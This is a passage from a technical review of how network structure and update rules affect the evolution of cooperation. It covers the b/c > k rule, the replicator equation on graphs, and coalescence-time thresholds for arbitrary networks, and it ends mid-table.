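The proof covers networks with triangles, where pair approximation isn't expected to be accurate, so the threshold for the donation game doesn't depend on the method that first produced it. Other predictions of pair approximation are less reliable. Wang and colleagues point out that in group games on regular networks the exact threshold depends on the clustering coefficient, which pair approximation ignores. *Evolutionary games on networks with negative edge-based environmental feedback* (2026) compares the method with simulations of games in which the players' behaviour changes their environment. On a random network where everyone has ten neighbours, pair approximation predicted the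 right direction of change, but the simulated populations moved more slowly than predicted. Pair approximation also ignores longer-range correlations, which matter more on the square lattice, with its many short loops, than on a random network with the same number of neighbours.

### The replicator equation on graphs

*The Replicator Equation on Graphs* (Ohtsuki and Nowak, 2006) extended the same reasoning from the donation game to the general prisoner's dilemma, the snowdrift game and the stag hunt.

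The standard replicator equation describes a large well-mixed population. The share of cooperators x changes at the rate

x(1 − x) × (average payoff of cooperators − average payoff of defectors)

Ohtsuki and Nowak found that on a large regular network with more than two neighbours each, weak selection leads to the same equation, but for a game with different payoffs. The network leaves R and P as they are, adds an amount H to the sucker's payoff S and subtracts H from the temptation T. Under death-birth updating,

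H = [(k + 1)(R − P) + S − T] / [(k + 1)(k − 2)]

H has two parts. The first, R − P, compares what each strategy earns against itself, which matters because individuals with the same strategy cluster. The second, S − T, compares what each strategy earns against the other, which matters because the two compete for the same sites. Under death-birth updating, the first part has k + 1 times the weight of the second. As k grows, H shrinks towards zero and the dynamics approach those of a well-mixed population.

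The table shows the effect on particular games. The first two rows are donation games with c = 1, and the last is the snowdrift game with b = 4 and c = 2.

| Game | k | R, S, T, P | H | New R, S, T, P | Result on the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donation game, b = 3 | 4 | 2, −1, 3, 0 | 0.6 | 2, −0.4, 2.4, 0 | Defectors take over |
| Donation game, b = 5 | 4 | 4, −1, 5, 0 | 1.4 | 4, 0.4, 3.6, 0 | Cooperators take over |
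| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 5, 0, 8, 1 | 2 | 5, 2, 6, 1 | Half cooperate |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 15, 0, 16, 8 | 3 | 15, 3, 13, 8 | Cooperators take over if they start above 5/7 |
| Snowdrift game | 4 | 3, 2, 4, 0 | 1.3 | 3, 3.3, 2.7, 0 | Cooperators take over |

In a well-mixed population, defectors would win the first four games outright. On a network, the donation game with b = 5 becomes a game in which cooperating is always better. The other two prisoner's dilemmas become a snowdrift game, in which cooperators and defectors coexist, and a stag hunt, in which the outcome depends on the starting share of cooperators. A single threshold like b/c > k therefore works for the donation game but not for the general prisoner's dilemma, where a network can help cooperators without letting them win.

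In the snowdrift game, death-birth updating on a regular network always raises the share of cooperators. Hauert and Doebeli found that lattices often lower it, but their players used a form of pairwise comparison. For that rule, Ohtsuki and Nowak obtained a different H, which is negative when b/c is below 3/2. This corresponds to T above 1.5 on Hauert and Doebeli's scale, and is consistent with the loss of cooperation they found at medium and high T. The agreement is only qualitative, since Hauert and Doebeli's simulations did not use weak selection.

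Networks can also help a population coordinate on the better of two conventions. Suppose that two players get 2.8 each if both choose A and 2 each if both choose B. If they choose differently, the A player gets nothing and the B player gets 1. In a well-mixed population, A spreads only if more than 53% already use it, so B, the safer choice, has the better chance from a random start. On a network with k = 4 and death-birth updating, the threshold for A falls to 45%.

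The equation also covers games with more than two strategies. Ohtsuki and Nowak give a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a well-mixed population swings ever more widely between the three strategies until some die out. But under death-birth updating on a network where everyone has three neighbours, the same game settles into a stable mixture of all three. In zero-sum games, the network changes how fast the mix of strategies evolves but not the path it follows.

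Like the derivation of b/c > k, the equation relies on pair approximation and describes average behaviour in an infinite population. *Analytical Framework for the Approximate Master Equation* (2026) uses a finer method, which tracks individuals by how many of their neighbours use each strategy instead of tracking only linked pairs. Under pairwise comparison and weak selection, its result is consistent with Ohtsuki and Nowak's, which gives some reassurance about the use of pair approximation.

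## How update rules decide whether structure helps

The rule b/c > k holds under death-birth updating. With birth-death updating on the same network, selection opposes cooperation however large b/c is. Ohtsuki, Pacheco and Nowak (2007), in *Evolutionary graph theory*, found that under weak selection neighbourhoods settle at the same mix of cooperators and defectors with death-birth, birth-death and imitation updating. Cooperators therefore have, on average, one more cooperating neighbour than defectors do under all three rules, so clustering does not explain why death-birth and birth-death updating give different results.

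Clustering surrounds cooperators with neighbors who help them, but it also makes them compete with those neighbors for places in the network. The update rule determines how much of the help this competition cancels.

### When rivals are neighbours

Under birth-death updating, the number of cooperators changes only when a cooperator and a defector are linked and the offspring of one replaces the other. On a regular network each is equally likely to place its offspring on the other's node, so the outcome depends on which of the two is more likely to reproduce. The payoffs are the same as in the death-birth calculation, except that these rivals also play each other:

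cooperator: b(k − 1)q(C|C) − ck

defector: b(k − 1)q(C|D) + b

The defector's additional b comes from its rival. It makes up for the cooperator's one extra cooperating neighbour, so both have the same number of cooperating neighbours and the defector is ahead by ck. The benefit has dropped out of the comparison. With k = 4, c = 1 and half the population cooperating, the average payoffs of the two rivals are:

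| Benefit b | Death-birth: cooperator against defector | Birth-death: cooperator against defector |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 against 3 | 2 against 6 |
| 5 | 6 against 5 | 6 against 10 |
| 50 | 96 against 50 | 96 against 100 |

Pairwise comparison has the same problem, because the updating individual compares itself with one neighbour. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Imitation dynamics on networks with incomplete information*, give the exact critical ratio for this rule on a regular network as 1 − N, the same as in a well-mixed population. The ratio is negative, so selection could favour paying a cost to harm others but not to help them. Cooperators did survive under pairwise comparison in Szabó and Tőke's lattice model, but under strong selection and in a milder game.

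The names of the rules suggest that the order of birth and death is what matters. In fact it is the step at which fitness counts. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* (2019) compares four rules on networks where every node's links have the same total strength, which includes all regular networks:

| First step, across the whole population | Second step, among neighbours | Does structure help cooperators? |
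|---|---|---|
| Fitter individuals are more likely to reproduce | Offspring replaces a random neighbour | No |
| Less fit individuals are more likely to die | Random neighbour fills the site | No |
| Random individual reproduces | Less fit neighbours are more likely to die | Yes |
| Random individual dies | Fitter neighbours are more likely to fill the site | Yes |

The last two rules have the same threshold. In both, the neighbours of a single node compete with each other, so the rivals are two steps apart.

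Real populations do not follow a strict sequence of one birth and one death, and Zukewich, Kurella and colleagues (2013) found it troubling that cooperation should depend on such a simplification. In *Consolidating Birth-Death and Death-Birth Processes in Structured Populations*, they mixed the two standard rules, using death-birth with probability p at each step and birth-death otherwise. *Mixed updating in structured populations* (Brewster, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this mixture favors cooperation on a regular network when b/c > k/p. With k = 4, the threshold is 4 for pure death-birth, 8 for an even mix and 40 if one step in ten is death-birth. Cooperation is ruled out entirely only under pure birth-death updating, though a population close to that extreme needs a very large b/c.

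### Where the cost of a gift falls

Taylor, Day and Wild (2007), in *Evolution of cooperation in a finite homogeneous graph*, found the same contrast by tracing the effects of a single gift. A gift raises the recipient's chance of reproducing, but the population size is fixed, so another individual must lose its place. Whether the gift helps the donor's strategy spread depends on how closely those who lose places are related to the donor. Relatedness here means sharing a strategy through common descent, which can include copying.

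A large ring shows how this works. Near the donor, relatedness falls in equal steps. Suppose that it is 1 for the donor itself, 0.9 for its neighbours, 0.8 two steps away and 0.7 three steps away. The donor gives b to one neighbour at a cost of c:

| | Birth-death | Death-birth |
|---|---|---|
| Relatedness of the recipient | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Relatedness of those who lose places to the recipient | 1 and 0.8 | 0.9 and 0.7 |
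| Net effect of the benefit | 0 | +0.1b |
| Relatedness of those who gain places from the donor | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.8 and 0.8 |
| Net effect of the cost | −0.1c | −0.2c |

Under birth-death updating, the recipient's additional offspring replace its own neighbours, one of whom is the donor. These neighbours are on average as closely related to the donor as the recipient is, so the gift has no net benefit and the donor still bears its cost. Under death-birth updating, the recipient fills more of the empty sites next to it, and the other neighbours of those sites fill fewer. Those neighbours are less closely related to the donor, so part of the benefit remains, and selection favours the gift if 0.1b > 0.2c. This is equivalent to b/c > 2, the condition that direct calculation gives for the ring.

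Taylor and colleagues proved the result for networks so symmetrical that any two nodes can trade places without changing the network. Under birth-death updating, the condition is the same as in a well-mixed population, whatever the network and whoever plays with whom. Under death-birth updating it is

b/c > k(N − 2)/(N − 2k)

This is also the finite-population threshold that Chen later proved for all regular networks. With k = 3, it is 3.4 for two linked rings of 18 individuals each and 6 for two linked rings of five each. If everyone has more than N/2 neighbours, cooperation cannot win even under death-birth updating, because nearly everyone is then a rival of nearly everyone else. In simulations with three neighbours each and between 6 and 20 individuals, the formula predicted the outcomes well even though the game had a moderate effect on fitness.

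### Imitation and the k + 2 threshold

Because the updating individual's own fitness also counts under imitation updating, the rule combines two kinds of contest. Where two neighbours of the updating individual compete, the cooperator leads by b − ck. Where the updating individual competes with a neighbour, the cooperator trails by ck. Counting pairs with different strategies in the settled neighbourhoods gives k contests between neighbours for every two that involve the updating individual. Cooperators come out ahead overall if k(b − ck) − 2ck > 0, or

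b/c > k + 2

On the square lattice the threshold is 6 instead of 4.

Ohtsuki and colleagues explain the k + 2 threshold for imitation updating with self-loops. Keeping one's own strategy is the same as copying oneself, so imitation is death-birth updating on a network where every node also has a link to itself. Both ends of that link attach to the same node, which raises its number of link ends from k to k + 2. An exact calculation for the ring, where k = 2, gives b/c > 4, which matches k + 2.

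The loops raise the threshold because individuals learn from themselves but do not play against themselves. *Evolutionary Dynamics with Self-Interaction Learning in Networked Systems* (Zeng, Feng and Szolnoki, 2025) models loops that apply to both learning and play. On a large regular network with k = 4 and loops as strong as ordinary links, its formula gives a threshold of 3, compared with 4 without loops. The threshold is lower because a cooperator now receives some of its own help, much as in Nowak and May's original lattice, though this is a strong assumption to make about a donation.

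Wang, Zhou and colleagues connected these rules by varying how much information an individual uses. In their model, the updating individual sees s randomly chosen neighbours and gives some weight to its own payoff. If it gives its own payoff no weight, the threshold is the same for every s from two upwards, because any two visible neighbours are rivals two steps apart. If it weighs itself equally with each neighbour it sees, the threshold in a large population is

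k + 2(k − 1)/(s − 1)

With k = 6, the critical benefit-to-cost ratio is 16 for two visible neighbours, 11 for three and 8 for all six, which is again k + 2. With one visible neighbour, the rule becomes pairwise comparison and there is no positive threshold. Seeing more neighbours therefore helps cooperation if people also consider their own success, even though playing with more neighbours hurts it. As the weight on one's own payoff approaches one, the condition approaches that of a well-mixed population.

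### Playing on one network, learning on another

People often learn from others they never play with. Ohtsuki, Nowak and Pacheco (2007), in *Breaking the symmetry between interaction and replacement in evolutionary dynamics on graphs*, gave each individual h partners to play with and g role models to learn from, of whom l were the same people. Strategies spread only along learning links, so a cooperator's partners are more likely than average to cooperate only if they are also role models. When two individuals compete for a site under death-birth updating, the cooperator has on average l/g more cooperating partners than the defector, instead of one more. It pays c for each of its h partners, so its lead is bl/g − ch, and selection favours cooperation if

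b/c > hg/l

| Partners h | Role models g | Overlap l | Threshold under death-birth | Threshold under imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 12 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | Never | Never |

The imitation column uses b/c > h(g + 2)/l, from the longer companion paper, which also confirms that birth-death updating never favours cooperation. Under death-birth updating, it makes no difference whether individuals have many partners and few role models or the reverse, but under imitation, cooperation does better when they have few partners and many role models. Simulations on random regular networks of 100 and 500 individuals matched the death-birth formula apart from a small error that shrank in inverse proportion to population size.

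In the donation game, any mismatch between the people one plays with and the people one learns from makes cooperation harder. In the snowdrift game, cooperators can have the advantage even when the two sets of people do not overlap at all. Group games may also differ from the donation game. *Evolution of cooperation in multiplex networks through asymmetry between interaction and replacement* (2023) reports public goods simulations in which widening the learning network at first reduced cooperation, as the theory would suggest, but widening it further stopped the decline or partly reversed it.

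### Unequal access to information

The formula hg/l applies when everyone has the same number of role models. If all role models are also partners, then l = g and the threshold is h, so removing learning links evenly does not change it. Zhao, Zhou and Li (2026), in *Evolution of cooperation with temporal information*, found the same on a small lattice where everyone played with eight neighbours. The threshold was 20.44 whether each individual could learn from all eight, from six or from four.

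Removing the links unevenly lowered the threshold. With the average number of role models held fixed, it fell further as individuals differed more in how many they had. Someone with only one role model copies that person at every update. A cooperator with many learning links to such people therefore tends to gain cooperating partners, who help it in return. The effect was largest when the individuals with many role models had few partners. Payoffs in this model are averages over partners, so a few partners switching to cooperation raise the payoff more for someone with few partners.

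Zhao and colleagues found the opposite when a single network served for both playing and learning. In that case, more unequal degrees raised the threshold, so whether inequality helps depends on which links are unequal.

They also let the learning links change over time, using records of contacts in an office, a high school and a village. People played with everyone they had met during the whole period but learned only from those they had met in the current time window. Thresholds were lower than with fixed learning links in all three settings, and lower still with shorter windows, which leave fewer and more uneven links. A very uneven learning network may also split into disconnected pieces, and cooperation then cannot reach everyone until the links change. Putting the most favourable networks first in the sequence cut the threshold by nearly half in the best cases.

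### Updating at different rates

The standard rules also assume that everyone reconsiders their strategy equally often. In *Doubly heterogeneous networks facilitate the emergence of collective cooperation*, Meng, Cornelius and colleagues (2023) gave each individual its own update rate, under death-birth copying with averaged payoffs and weak selection. They compared four types of network, each with about 100 nodes and an average of six neighbours per node, and estimated each fixation probability from ten million runs.

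When all individuals updated at the same rate, the scale-free network had the highest threshold and the regular network the lowest. When each individual updated at a rate of 1/k, so that hubs rarely changed their strategy, the order reversed, and the threshold on the scale-free network fell below the average degree. When hubs updated more often than others, the scale-free network did even worse than with equal rates.

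In a network of two linked hubs, each with its own outer nodes, cooperation usually has to take over one hub, then that hub's neighbours, then the other hub and finally the rest. A cooperating hub that updates often is likely to copy one of its many defecting neighbours before they copy it. A hub that updates slowly stays cooperative long enough for them to copy it. In the payoff calculation, a cooperator has more than one extra cooperating neighbour on average when hubs update slowly, and less than one when they update often.

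Meng and colleagues also searched numerically for the update rates that minimise the threshold, and on uneven networks the best rates again fell as individuals had more neighbours. The result depends on well-connected people being slower to change their minds, and whether they are would need evidence from real populations. *Dynamical heterogeneity reverses structural suppression of cooperation* (2026) gives each individual its own update rule. Cooperation increased when newcomers to the network preferred to link to well-informed individuals who put more weight on their own information. The mechanism is probably similar, since a hub that relies on its own information rarely copies anyone.

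### Is network reciprocity kin selection?

Nowak listed kin selection and network reciprocity as separate mechanisms. Several evolutionary biologists replied in 2007 that network reciprocity was an instance of kin selection. Alan Grafen rederived the condition for the ring from inclusive fitness, which adds up an act's effects on everyone, weighted by their relatedness to the actor. Laurent Lehmann, Laurent Keller and David Sumpter argued the same for a wider set of networks, as did Taylor and colleagues.

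Inclusive fitness theorists do not rely only on the resemblance between b/c > k and Hamilton's rule. Peter Taylor showed in 1992 that when offspring settle near their parents, competition with relatives can exactly cancel the advantage of helping them. Years before anyone stated the rule for networks, inclusive fitness theory could therefore explain why birth-death updating fails, and the same calculation explains why death-birth updating succeeds. Relatedness also appears in the network theorists' mathematics. In the pair approximation of Ohtsuki, Nowak and Pacheco, an individual shares a common ancestor with a learning neighbour with probability 1/(g − 1), and otherwise that neighbour is effectively a random member of the population. Partners who are not also learning neighbours are unrelated in this sense, and selection never favours cooperating with them.

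Hamilton's rule in its simplest form nevertheless gives the wrong answer. With relatedness 1/(k − 1), it predicts a threshold of k − 1 under every update rule, but the correct threshold depends on who competes with whom, which the network and the update rule determine. Defenders of kin selection accept this and include the competition in their calculations.

The best argument for treating network reciprocity as separate from kin selection is that the network model raises questions that thinking about kinship does not. Ohtsuki and colleagues predicted that people playing a one-off prisoner's dilemma on an assigned network would cooperate more if they had fewer neighbours, and that animals with more social connections would cooperate less. Both predictions can be tested without measuring relatedness, and the players in the first can be strangers. But inclusive fitness theory implies the same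 predictions, because relatedness between neighbours falls as the number of neighbours rises. Confirming them would show that network structure matters, but would not settle whether to call the mechanism network reciprocity or kin selection.

The methods also differ in scope. Taylor and colleagues assume small effects that add up, which for a two-player game means R + P = S + T. The donation game satisfies this condition but the customary prisoner's dilemma does not, whereas the replicator equation on graphs covers both. This difference matters less under weak selection. Richter (2018), in *Properties of interaction networks, structure coefficients, and benefit-to-cost ratios*, explains that a single number for each regular network is then enough to determine, for any payoffs, which of two strategies is more likely to take over from a single individual. That number can be calculated from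 the donation game's threshold, and Richter credits the formula to both inclusive fitness and network theorists. For the donation game under weak selection, the two groups agree on every threshold but disagree about classification. The choice of method makes a practical difference under strong selection and in games where strategies coexist.

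## The exact condition for any network

The rule b/c > k assumes that everyone has the same number of neighbours. For uneven networks, theorists at first had only approximations. For example, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2013) concluded in *Evolution of Cooperation in a Heterogeneous Graph* that b/c must exceed the average degree if cooperators bear the cost c separately for each neighbour. Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2016) gave an exact condition in *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (published in *Nature* in 2017). It holds on any connected network under weak selection and death-birth updating, if each individual's payoff is the average over its neighbours rather than the sum. Links may differ in strength. A link that is twice as strong counts twice as much in the average payoff, and a strategy is twice as likely to spread along it.

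### Tracing strategies back to their source

Without selection, an individual that updates copies a random neighbour, and is more likely to copy one it is strongly linked to. One can trace its strategy back to the neighbour it copied, then to whomever that neighbour had copied, and so on. This path is a random walk on the network.

Two such walks, starting from two different individuals, wander until they land on the same node. From there they continue as one, because both strategies come from the individual on that node. The coalescence time τ(i, j) is the average number of steps before the walks from nodes i and j meet, if one of the two walkers, chosen at random, moves at each step. The idea comes from population genetics, which traces genes back to a common ancestor in the same way. The coalescence times satisfy

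τ(i, i) = 0

τ(i, j) = 1 + ½ × (average of τ(k, j) over i's neighbours k) + ½ × (average of τ(i, k) over j's neighbours k)

where strong links count for more in the averages. There is one such equation for each pair of nodes, and together they have exactly one solution.

Coalescence times also measure how long two individuals have different strategies. Suppose one cooperator appears at a random node among defectors. At any later moment, i and j can differ only if their walks back to the start have not met. Allen and colleagues show that, without selection, τ(i, j) is the expected total time during which i and j differ. If one strategy takes over after an expected time T, i and j have the same strategy for an expected time of T − τ(i, j).

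### Comparing a cooperator with its rivals

Under death-birth updating, individuals compete with others two steps away. Let t1, t2 and t3 be the average coalescence times between the two ends of a random walk of one, two and three steps. The walk starts at a node chosen with probability proportional to the total strength of its links, because well-connected nodes have more influence on which strategy takes over.

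A cooperator pays c for the whole time T. Its neighbour, one step away, has the same strategy for T − t1, so the cooperator receives b for that long. A rival two steps away pays c for T − t2. The rival's neighbour is three steps from the cooperator, so the rival receives b for T − t3. The totals are

cooperator: b(T − t1) − cT

rival: b(T − t3) − c(T − t2)

T cancels, and the cooperator is ahead if b(t3 − t1) > c × t2. If t3 is larger than t1, selection therefore favours cooperation when b/c exceeds the critical ratio

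(b/c)* = t2 / (t3 − t1)

Above this ratio, a lone cooperator placed at random takes over the network with probability above 1/N, and a lone defector does so with probability below 1/N, so selection favours cooperation in both senses.

A chain of four individuals, A–B–C–D, is small enough to work by hand. Take A and B. If A moves, it can only move to B, and the walks meet. If B moves, it goes to A or to C with equal chance, so τ(A, B) = 1 + ¼ × τ(A, C). Solving all the equations gives:

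| Pair | Coalescence time |
|---|---|
| A and B, or C and D | 15/7 |
| B and C | 23/7 |
| A and C, or B and D | 32/7 |
| A and D | 39/7 |

Averaging over walks of each length gives t1 = 53/21, t2 = 32/21 and t3 = 61/21. The critical ratio is 32/(61 − 53) = 4, although the chain's average degree is only 1.5.

To see how weak selection must be for the predicted thresholds to hold, Allen and colleagues simulated four uneven networks of 100 nodes with a selection strength of 0.025 and c = 1. At these values, cooperating lowers fitness by 2.5%, the same reduction that experimenters had measured for a cooperative behaviour in yeast. The simulations, with half a million runs for each setting, confirmed the predicted thresholds.

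### Population size

The equations are easy to solve on a regular network with links of equal strength, because two walkers who leave the same node take N steps on average to meet again, whatever the wiring. Lengthening a random walk by one step has the same effect as moving one of two walkers. This uses up one step of their coalescence time, unless the walkers were on the same node, in which case they now need about N more steps. A one-step walk never ends where it started, and a two-step walk does so with probability 1/k. Meng and Masuda (2022), in *Perturbation theory for evolution of cooperation on networks*, list the results:

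- t1 = N − 1
- t2 = N − 2
- t3 = N + N/k − 3

The critical ratio is then (N − 2)/(N/k − 2), or

(b/c)* = k(N − 2)/(N − 2k)

Taylor and colleagues, and separately Chen, had already derived this condition by other methods. When each individual has four neighbours (k = 4), the threshold is 16 for a population of 10, 6 for 20, 4.26 for 100 and 4.02 for 1,000. The threshold is well above k whenever k is a sizeable fraction of the population.

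### Negative and infinite thresholds

If everyone has exactly N/2 neighbours, t3 equals t1 and the threshold is infinite, so no benefit is large enough. If everyone has more than N/2 neighbours, t3 is smaller than t1 and the threshold is negative. Cooperating then helps rivals more than it helps other cooperators, partly because a cooperator can be a neighbour of its rival but not of itself.

As under pairwise comparison, a negative threshold means that selection can favour spite, which is costly behaviour that harms others. The threshold on a complete network is again 1 − N, so selection favours spite if the harm is more than four times the cost in a group of five, or more than 99 times the cost in a group of 100. Selection therefore favours spite mainly in small groups, because harming one rival in a large population hardly improves anyone's relative position.

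Allen and colleagues computed the threshold for every connected network of up to seven nodes with equal links:

| Nodes | Networks | Positive threshold | Infinite | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 21 | 7 | 2 | 12 |
| 6 | 112 | 43 | 4 | 65 |
| 7 | 853 | 400 | 3 | 450 |

The chain is the only positive case among the four-node networks. Some six-node networks have the same list of degrees but different thresholds, so no formula that uses only each node's number of neighbours can be exact.

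### Stars

The star has an infinite threshold at every size. A random walk on a star alternates between the hub and the outer nodes, so a walk of one or three steps always connects the hub to an outer node. Because all outer nodes are equivalent, t3 equals t1.

Comparing payoffs leads to the same conclusion. When an outer node dies, the hub fills its place without competition. When the hub dies, the outer nodes compete to replace it. The hub was their only neighbour, so they all received the same benefit from it, and the cooperators among them are behind the defectors by c, whatever the value of b. The same argument applies to any network of two groups in which everyone is linked to all members of the other group and to nobody in their own.

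A single additional link can change this. Allen and colleagues call such changes "graph surgery". With many outer nodes, the thresholds are:

| Network | Threshold |
|---|---|
| One star | Infinite |
| Two equal stars, joined hub to hub | 2.5 |
| Two equal stars, joined hub to outer node | 3 |
| Two equal stars, joined outer node to outer node | 2.8 |
| "Ceiling fan": a star with its outer nodes linked in pairs | 8 |
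| "Wheel": a star with its outer nodes linked in a ring | 7.7 |
| Ten stars, every hub linked to every other | 1.6 |
| Very many stars, every hub linked to every other | 1.5 |

A figure caption in Allen and colleagues gives a critical benefit-to-cost ratio of 3 for two stars joined at outer nodes, but their derivation and a separate formula for stars joined by chains both give 14/5.

Two large stars with linked hubs help cooperation because outer nodes always copy their own hub, so each star tends to become uniform. Nearly everyone earns b − c in a star of cooperators and nothing in a star of defectors. The hubs occasionally copy each other, and the cooperating hub is more likely to be copied. If b is large enough, this advantage outweighs the disadvantage of cooperators inside a mixed star.

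These figures are limits as the number of outer nodes grows. With ten outer nodes per star, the threshold for two stars joined at their hubs is 2.7 instead of 2.5. A ceiling fan with ten outer nodes has a threshold of 15, and one with four has a negative threshold.

In the network of many stars, the average degree is close to 2 if each star has far more outer nodes than there are hubs. The threshold of 1.5 is lower, so linked stars are an exception to Ohtsuki and colleagues' conclusion that b/c must exceed the average degree.

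### Other games

The donation game's threshold settles other two-player games on any network, just as it does on regular ones. Weak selection makes cooperators more likely than defectors to take over from a single individual if

σR + S > T + σP, where σ = ((b/c)* + 1)/((b/c)* − 1)

In the usual prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, σ must exceed 2.5, so the network's donation-game threshold must be below 7/3. Two stars joined at their hubs fail this condition, but three stars with linked hubs meet it because their threshold is 2. If the threshold is infinite, σ = 1 and the condition becomes R + S > T + P, as in a large well-mixed population. No prisoner's dilemma satisfies this, but some coordination games do.

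### Joining uncooperative groups

Fotouhi, Momeni and colleagues (2018), in *Conjoining uncooperative societies facilitates evolution of cooperation*, applied the theorem to groups that cannot support cooperation on their own. Their main example is the clique, a group in which everyone has a link to everyone else. A single clique has a negative threshold. For large cliques of n members each, they found approximately these thresholds:

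| How the cliques are joined | Threshold | With n = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Two cliques, one direct link | n² | 2,500 |
| Two cliques, one go-between | 2n²/5 | 1,000 |
| Two cliques, a chain of two go-betweens | 4n | 200 |
| Ten cliques in a ring | 1.25n | 62.5 |

The formula for regular networks explains much of this. A member of a clique has about n neighbours, which is nearly the whole population if the clique is isolated. Joining m cliques barely changes the number of neighbours but raises the population to mn, so the threshold k(N − 2)/(N − 2k) becomes roughly nm/(m − 2). Fotouhi and colleagues obtained the same formula for a ring of m cliques and for m cliques around a single go-between. Adding cliques therefore lowers the threshold towards n but no further, which is still very demanding if the groups are large. Fotouhi and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open whether some way of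 joining large cliques gives a threshold that does not grow with n.

Allen and colleagues found a similar pattern for equal groups with very weak links between them. For 100 individuals, the threshold approaches 2,401 with two groups of 50, 10.8 with ten groups of ten, 4.3 with twenty groups of five, and 1 with fifty pairs. They also found that two equal groups have a lower threshold than two slightly unequal ones.

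Joining also helped random networks. Fotouhi and colleagues took ten random networks of 40 nodes with negative or very high thresholds and joined each pair by a single link in all 1,600 possible ways. In most cases the typical threshold improved substantially. In another example, sparsely linking four random networks, three with negative thresholds and one with a threshold of about 43, produced a combined network with a threshold of about 14.

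They also split the real friendship networks of two school classes, a karate club and a high school into communities. Each whole network had a better threshold than its separate communities. But splitting a network also makes each population smaller, which raises the threshold on its own, so this result does not show that the friendships between communities are unusually valuable.

Adding links within a network that is already connected usually has the opposite effect. Meng and Masuda changed one link at a time. In a scale-free network of 100 nodes, removing any link lowered the threshold and adding any link raised it. In a network of 62 bottlenose dolphins, removing a link lowered the threshold in all but two of the 150 cases they tried, but many of the possible new links lowered it too. Slightly weakening a link sometimes raised the threshold even though removing the link lowered it, so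 a link's effect is not proportional to its strength.

### Strong ties

Strong ties between pairs help cooperation most. Suppose that an individual picks a neighbour at random, with stronger links more likely to be chosen, and that this neighbour then picks one of its own neighbours in the same way. Let p be the probability that the second pick is the original individual. In large networks where no single node dominates, the threshold for b/c is one divided by a weighted average of p. If everyone has k equal links, p is 1/k, so the condition is again b/c > k.

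Unequal links raise p. In a large population where everyone has six equal links, the threshold is 6. If one of the six is ten times as strong as the others, and makes up the same share of the partner's total link strength, the threshold falls to 2.1. Even in a group of 100 where everyone is linked to everyone else, selection can favour cooperation if each individual has one partner with a link more than 12 times as strong as the rest. If that link is 100 times as strong, the threshold is 4.1, and it approaches 1 as the link gets stronger still.

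Allen and colleagues describe this result as a mathematical argument for the importance of stable partnerships. In the model, though, two people with a strong link both play together more and copy each other more. If people cooperate with a close partner but learn from someone else, the advantage shrinks, as in the models with separate networks for playing and learning.

### A survey of 1.3 million networks

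Allen and colleagues computed the threshold for 1.3 million random networks of up to 150 nodes, all with links of equal strength. They generated the networks from ten standard models, including models of scale-free networks and of loosely linked islands.

The threshold was positive for 71% of the networks, and every positive value was above the network's average degree. Positive thresholds were also above the average degree in all the networks with up to seven nodes. Linked stars are an exception, but random models evidently do not often produce such structures. Thresholds generally rose with the average degree until cooperation became impossible, and varied a great deal between networks with the same average degree.

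The average degree of a neighbour is a better predictor, and an earlier approximation had proposed it as the threshold for uneven networks. It is higher than the ordinary average because hubs are neighbours of many nodes. It was reasonably close to the actual threshold for many of the networks, but networks with the same average neighbour degree still had considerably different thresholds.

The theorem also gives thresholds for networks of real people:

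| Network | People | Average degree | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family, friends and co-workers in the Framingham Heart Study, 1971 | 5,253 | 6.5 | 7.96 |
| Facebook contacts | 4,039 | 43.7 | 48.5 |
| Co-authors of physics papers on general relativity | 4,159 | 6.5 | 6.6 |

The Framingham and co-author networks have the same average degree, but their thresholds differ by about 20%. With a threshold of 48.5, a Facebook-like network hardly differs from a well-mixed population in the donation game. But the calculation assumes that people cooperate with and learn from all their contacts equally, and someone with 44 contacts on Facebook probably does not.

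Whether an animal network can favour cooperation depends on how its links are defined. Allen and colleagues used records of associations among Grevy's zebras and among Asiatic wild asses. When every recorded association counted equally, the networks were dense and behaved like well-mixed populations. When associations that were more frequent than chance counted far more than the others, both networks could favour cooperation. They also analysed frequent associations among dolphins and grooming among rhesus macaques. Each threshold applies only to a behaviour that follows the recorded links, so a macaque's grooming partners may be a poor guide to whom it supports in a fight.

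### How far the calculation reaches

The theorem covers only weak selection. For stronger selection, one would generally have to track all 2ᴺ possible arrangements of cooperators and defectors. Allen and colleagues cite a 2015 proof by Rasmus Ibsen-Jensen, Krishnendu Chatterjee and Martin Nowak that no general formula or efficient algorithm exists for arbitrary selection strength unless P = NP. If P = NP, every problem whose solutions are quick to check would also be quick to solve, which most computer scientists doubt.

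Weak selection makes the problem manageable because the calculation only has to consider pairs of nodes. A network of 1,000 nodes still has about half a million pairs, and the Framingham network has nearly 14 million. The standard method of solving the equations for N nodes takes a number of steps proportional to N⁶, so doubling the population multiplies the work by 64. Approximate methods are much faster on networks with few links. Allen and colleagues solved a network of 1,000 nodes in 12 seconds on a 2011 laptop, but the Framingham network took 3.5 hours on a computing cluster and the co-author network took 23 hours.

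Wang and colleagues say that a personal laptop lacks the memory for about 1,000 nodes, presumably without such shortcuts, and that the largest population in the literature is still about 5,000. By contrast, a laptop can easily simulate a lattice of 160,000 nodes. Researchers have extended the method to other update rules, changing networks and group games, although games with more complicated payoffs require coalescence times for three or more individuals at once, which takes more computation.

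A network with a lower threshold does not always favour cooperation more strongly. *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* (McAvoy and Allen, 2019) compares two uneven networks of 50 nodes, with payoffs summed over neighbours. At b = 10 and c = 1, both networks favour cooperation, but the one with the higher threshold raises a lone cooperator's chance of taking over by more.

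The same happens with averaged payoffs. For weak selection, Allen and colleagues give the fixation probability of a lone cooperator as approximately

1/N + δ(b(t3 − t1) − c × t2)/(2N)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of t2 to t3 − t1, but the size of the effect depends on both values. Two stars joined at their hubs and a regular network with k = 4 illustrate this. Both networks have 100 nodes, with c = 1 and δ = 0.01. The neutral probability is 1%.

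| | Two joined stars | Regular network, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|
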